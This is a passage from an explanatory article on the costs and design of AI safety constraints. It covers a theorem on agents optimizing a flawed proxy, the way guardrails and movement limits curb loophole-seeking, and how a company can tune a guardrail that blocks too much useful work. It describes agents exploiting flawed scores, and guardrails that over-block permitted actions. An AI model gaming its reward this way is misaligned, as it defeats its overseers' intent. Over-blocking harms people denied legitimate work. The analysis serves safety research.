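A separate theorem in the paper covers the other end of the curve, where a highly capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its proxy contains an enormous amount of information. The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about others, or nothing about outcomes outside a known group of similar ones. Human preferences are more regular than that, and Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment to later work. They also leave open whether the result covers systems trained for a limited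 time and then deployed without further learning, as most current models are.

The kind of limit also matters. λ limits how far the agent moves from its starting behaviour, much as a quantilizer does. A guardrail that forbids particular actions still lets the agent optimize the flawed score using any other action, so it helps only if it happens to block the loophole. When researchers measure capability costs, a gain under a constraint is not by itself a reason to suspect an error in the experiment. The cost of safety cannot be negative when V is the best attainable value, but a real agent that optimizes a flawed score can do better under a constraint.

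### A better estimate or a different threshold

A company whose guardrail blocks too much useful work can raise the threshold or improve the risk estimate. In the email example from the beginning, the guardrail blocked a redacted contract with a true risk of 3% because it estimated the risk at 8%, above the 5% threshold. Raising the threshold to 8% would release the contract, but also any email whose true risk is 8%. A better estimate would release the contract without releasing those emails.

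The company can find out which change it needs by examining a sample of blocked actions. If most were safe by the company's own standard, the risk estimate is wrong. If most exceeded the threshold but people would gladly have accepted the risk, the threshold is too strict, and the company can use the marginal rule to decide which way to move it. If the guardrail cannot distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones, as with the two suppliers, it needs more information.

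Better estimates are worth most under a strict standard, as in the maze experiment. An improvement can't be worth more than the cost of conservatism. In the email example that cost was 15 per request, so an extra check that costs 20 in time and computation is not worth running, however accurate it is. Once the estimated risk is well below the chance that the model is wrong, the company should work on the model's assumptions instead.

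A better risk estimate also uses up a hidden safety margin. When Nemirovski and Shapiro tuned their portfolio, its profit rose, but its risk went from far below the limit to just under it. If a company was content with its old guardrail partly because the real risk was far below the stated limit, it should lower the limit when it improves the estimate. Even with the lower limit, a more accurate guardrail can match the old level of safety while blocking fewer safe actions.
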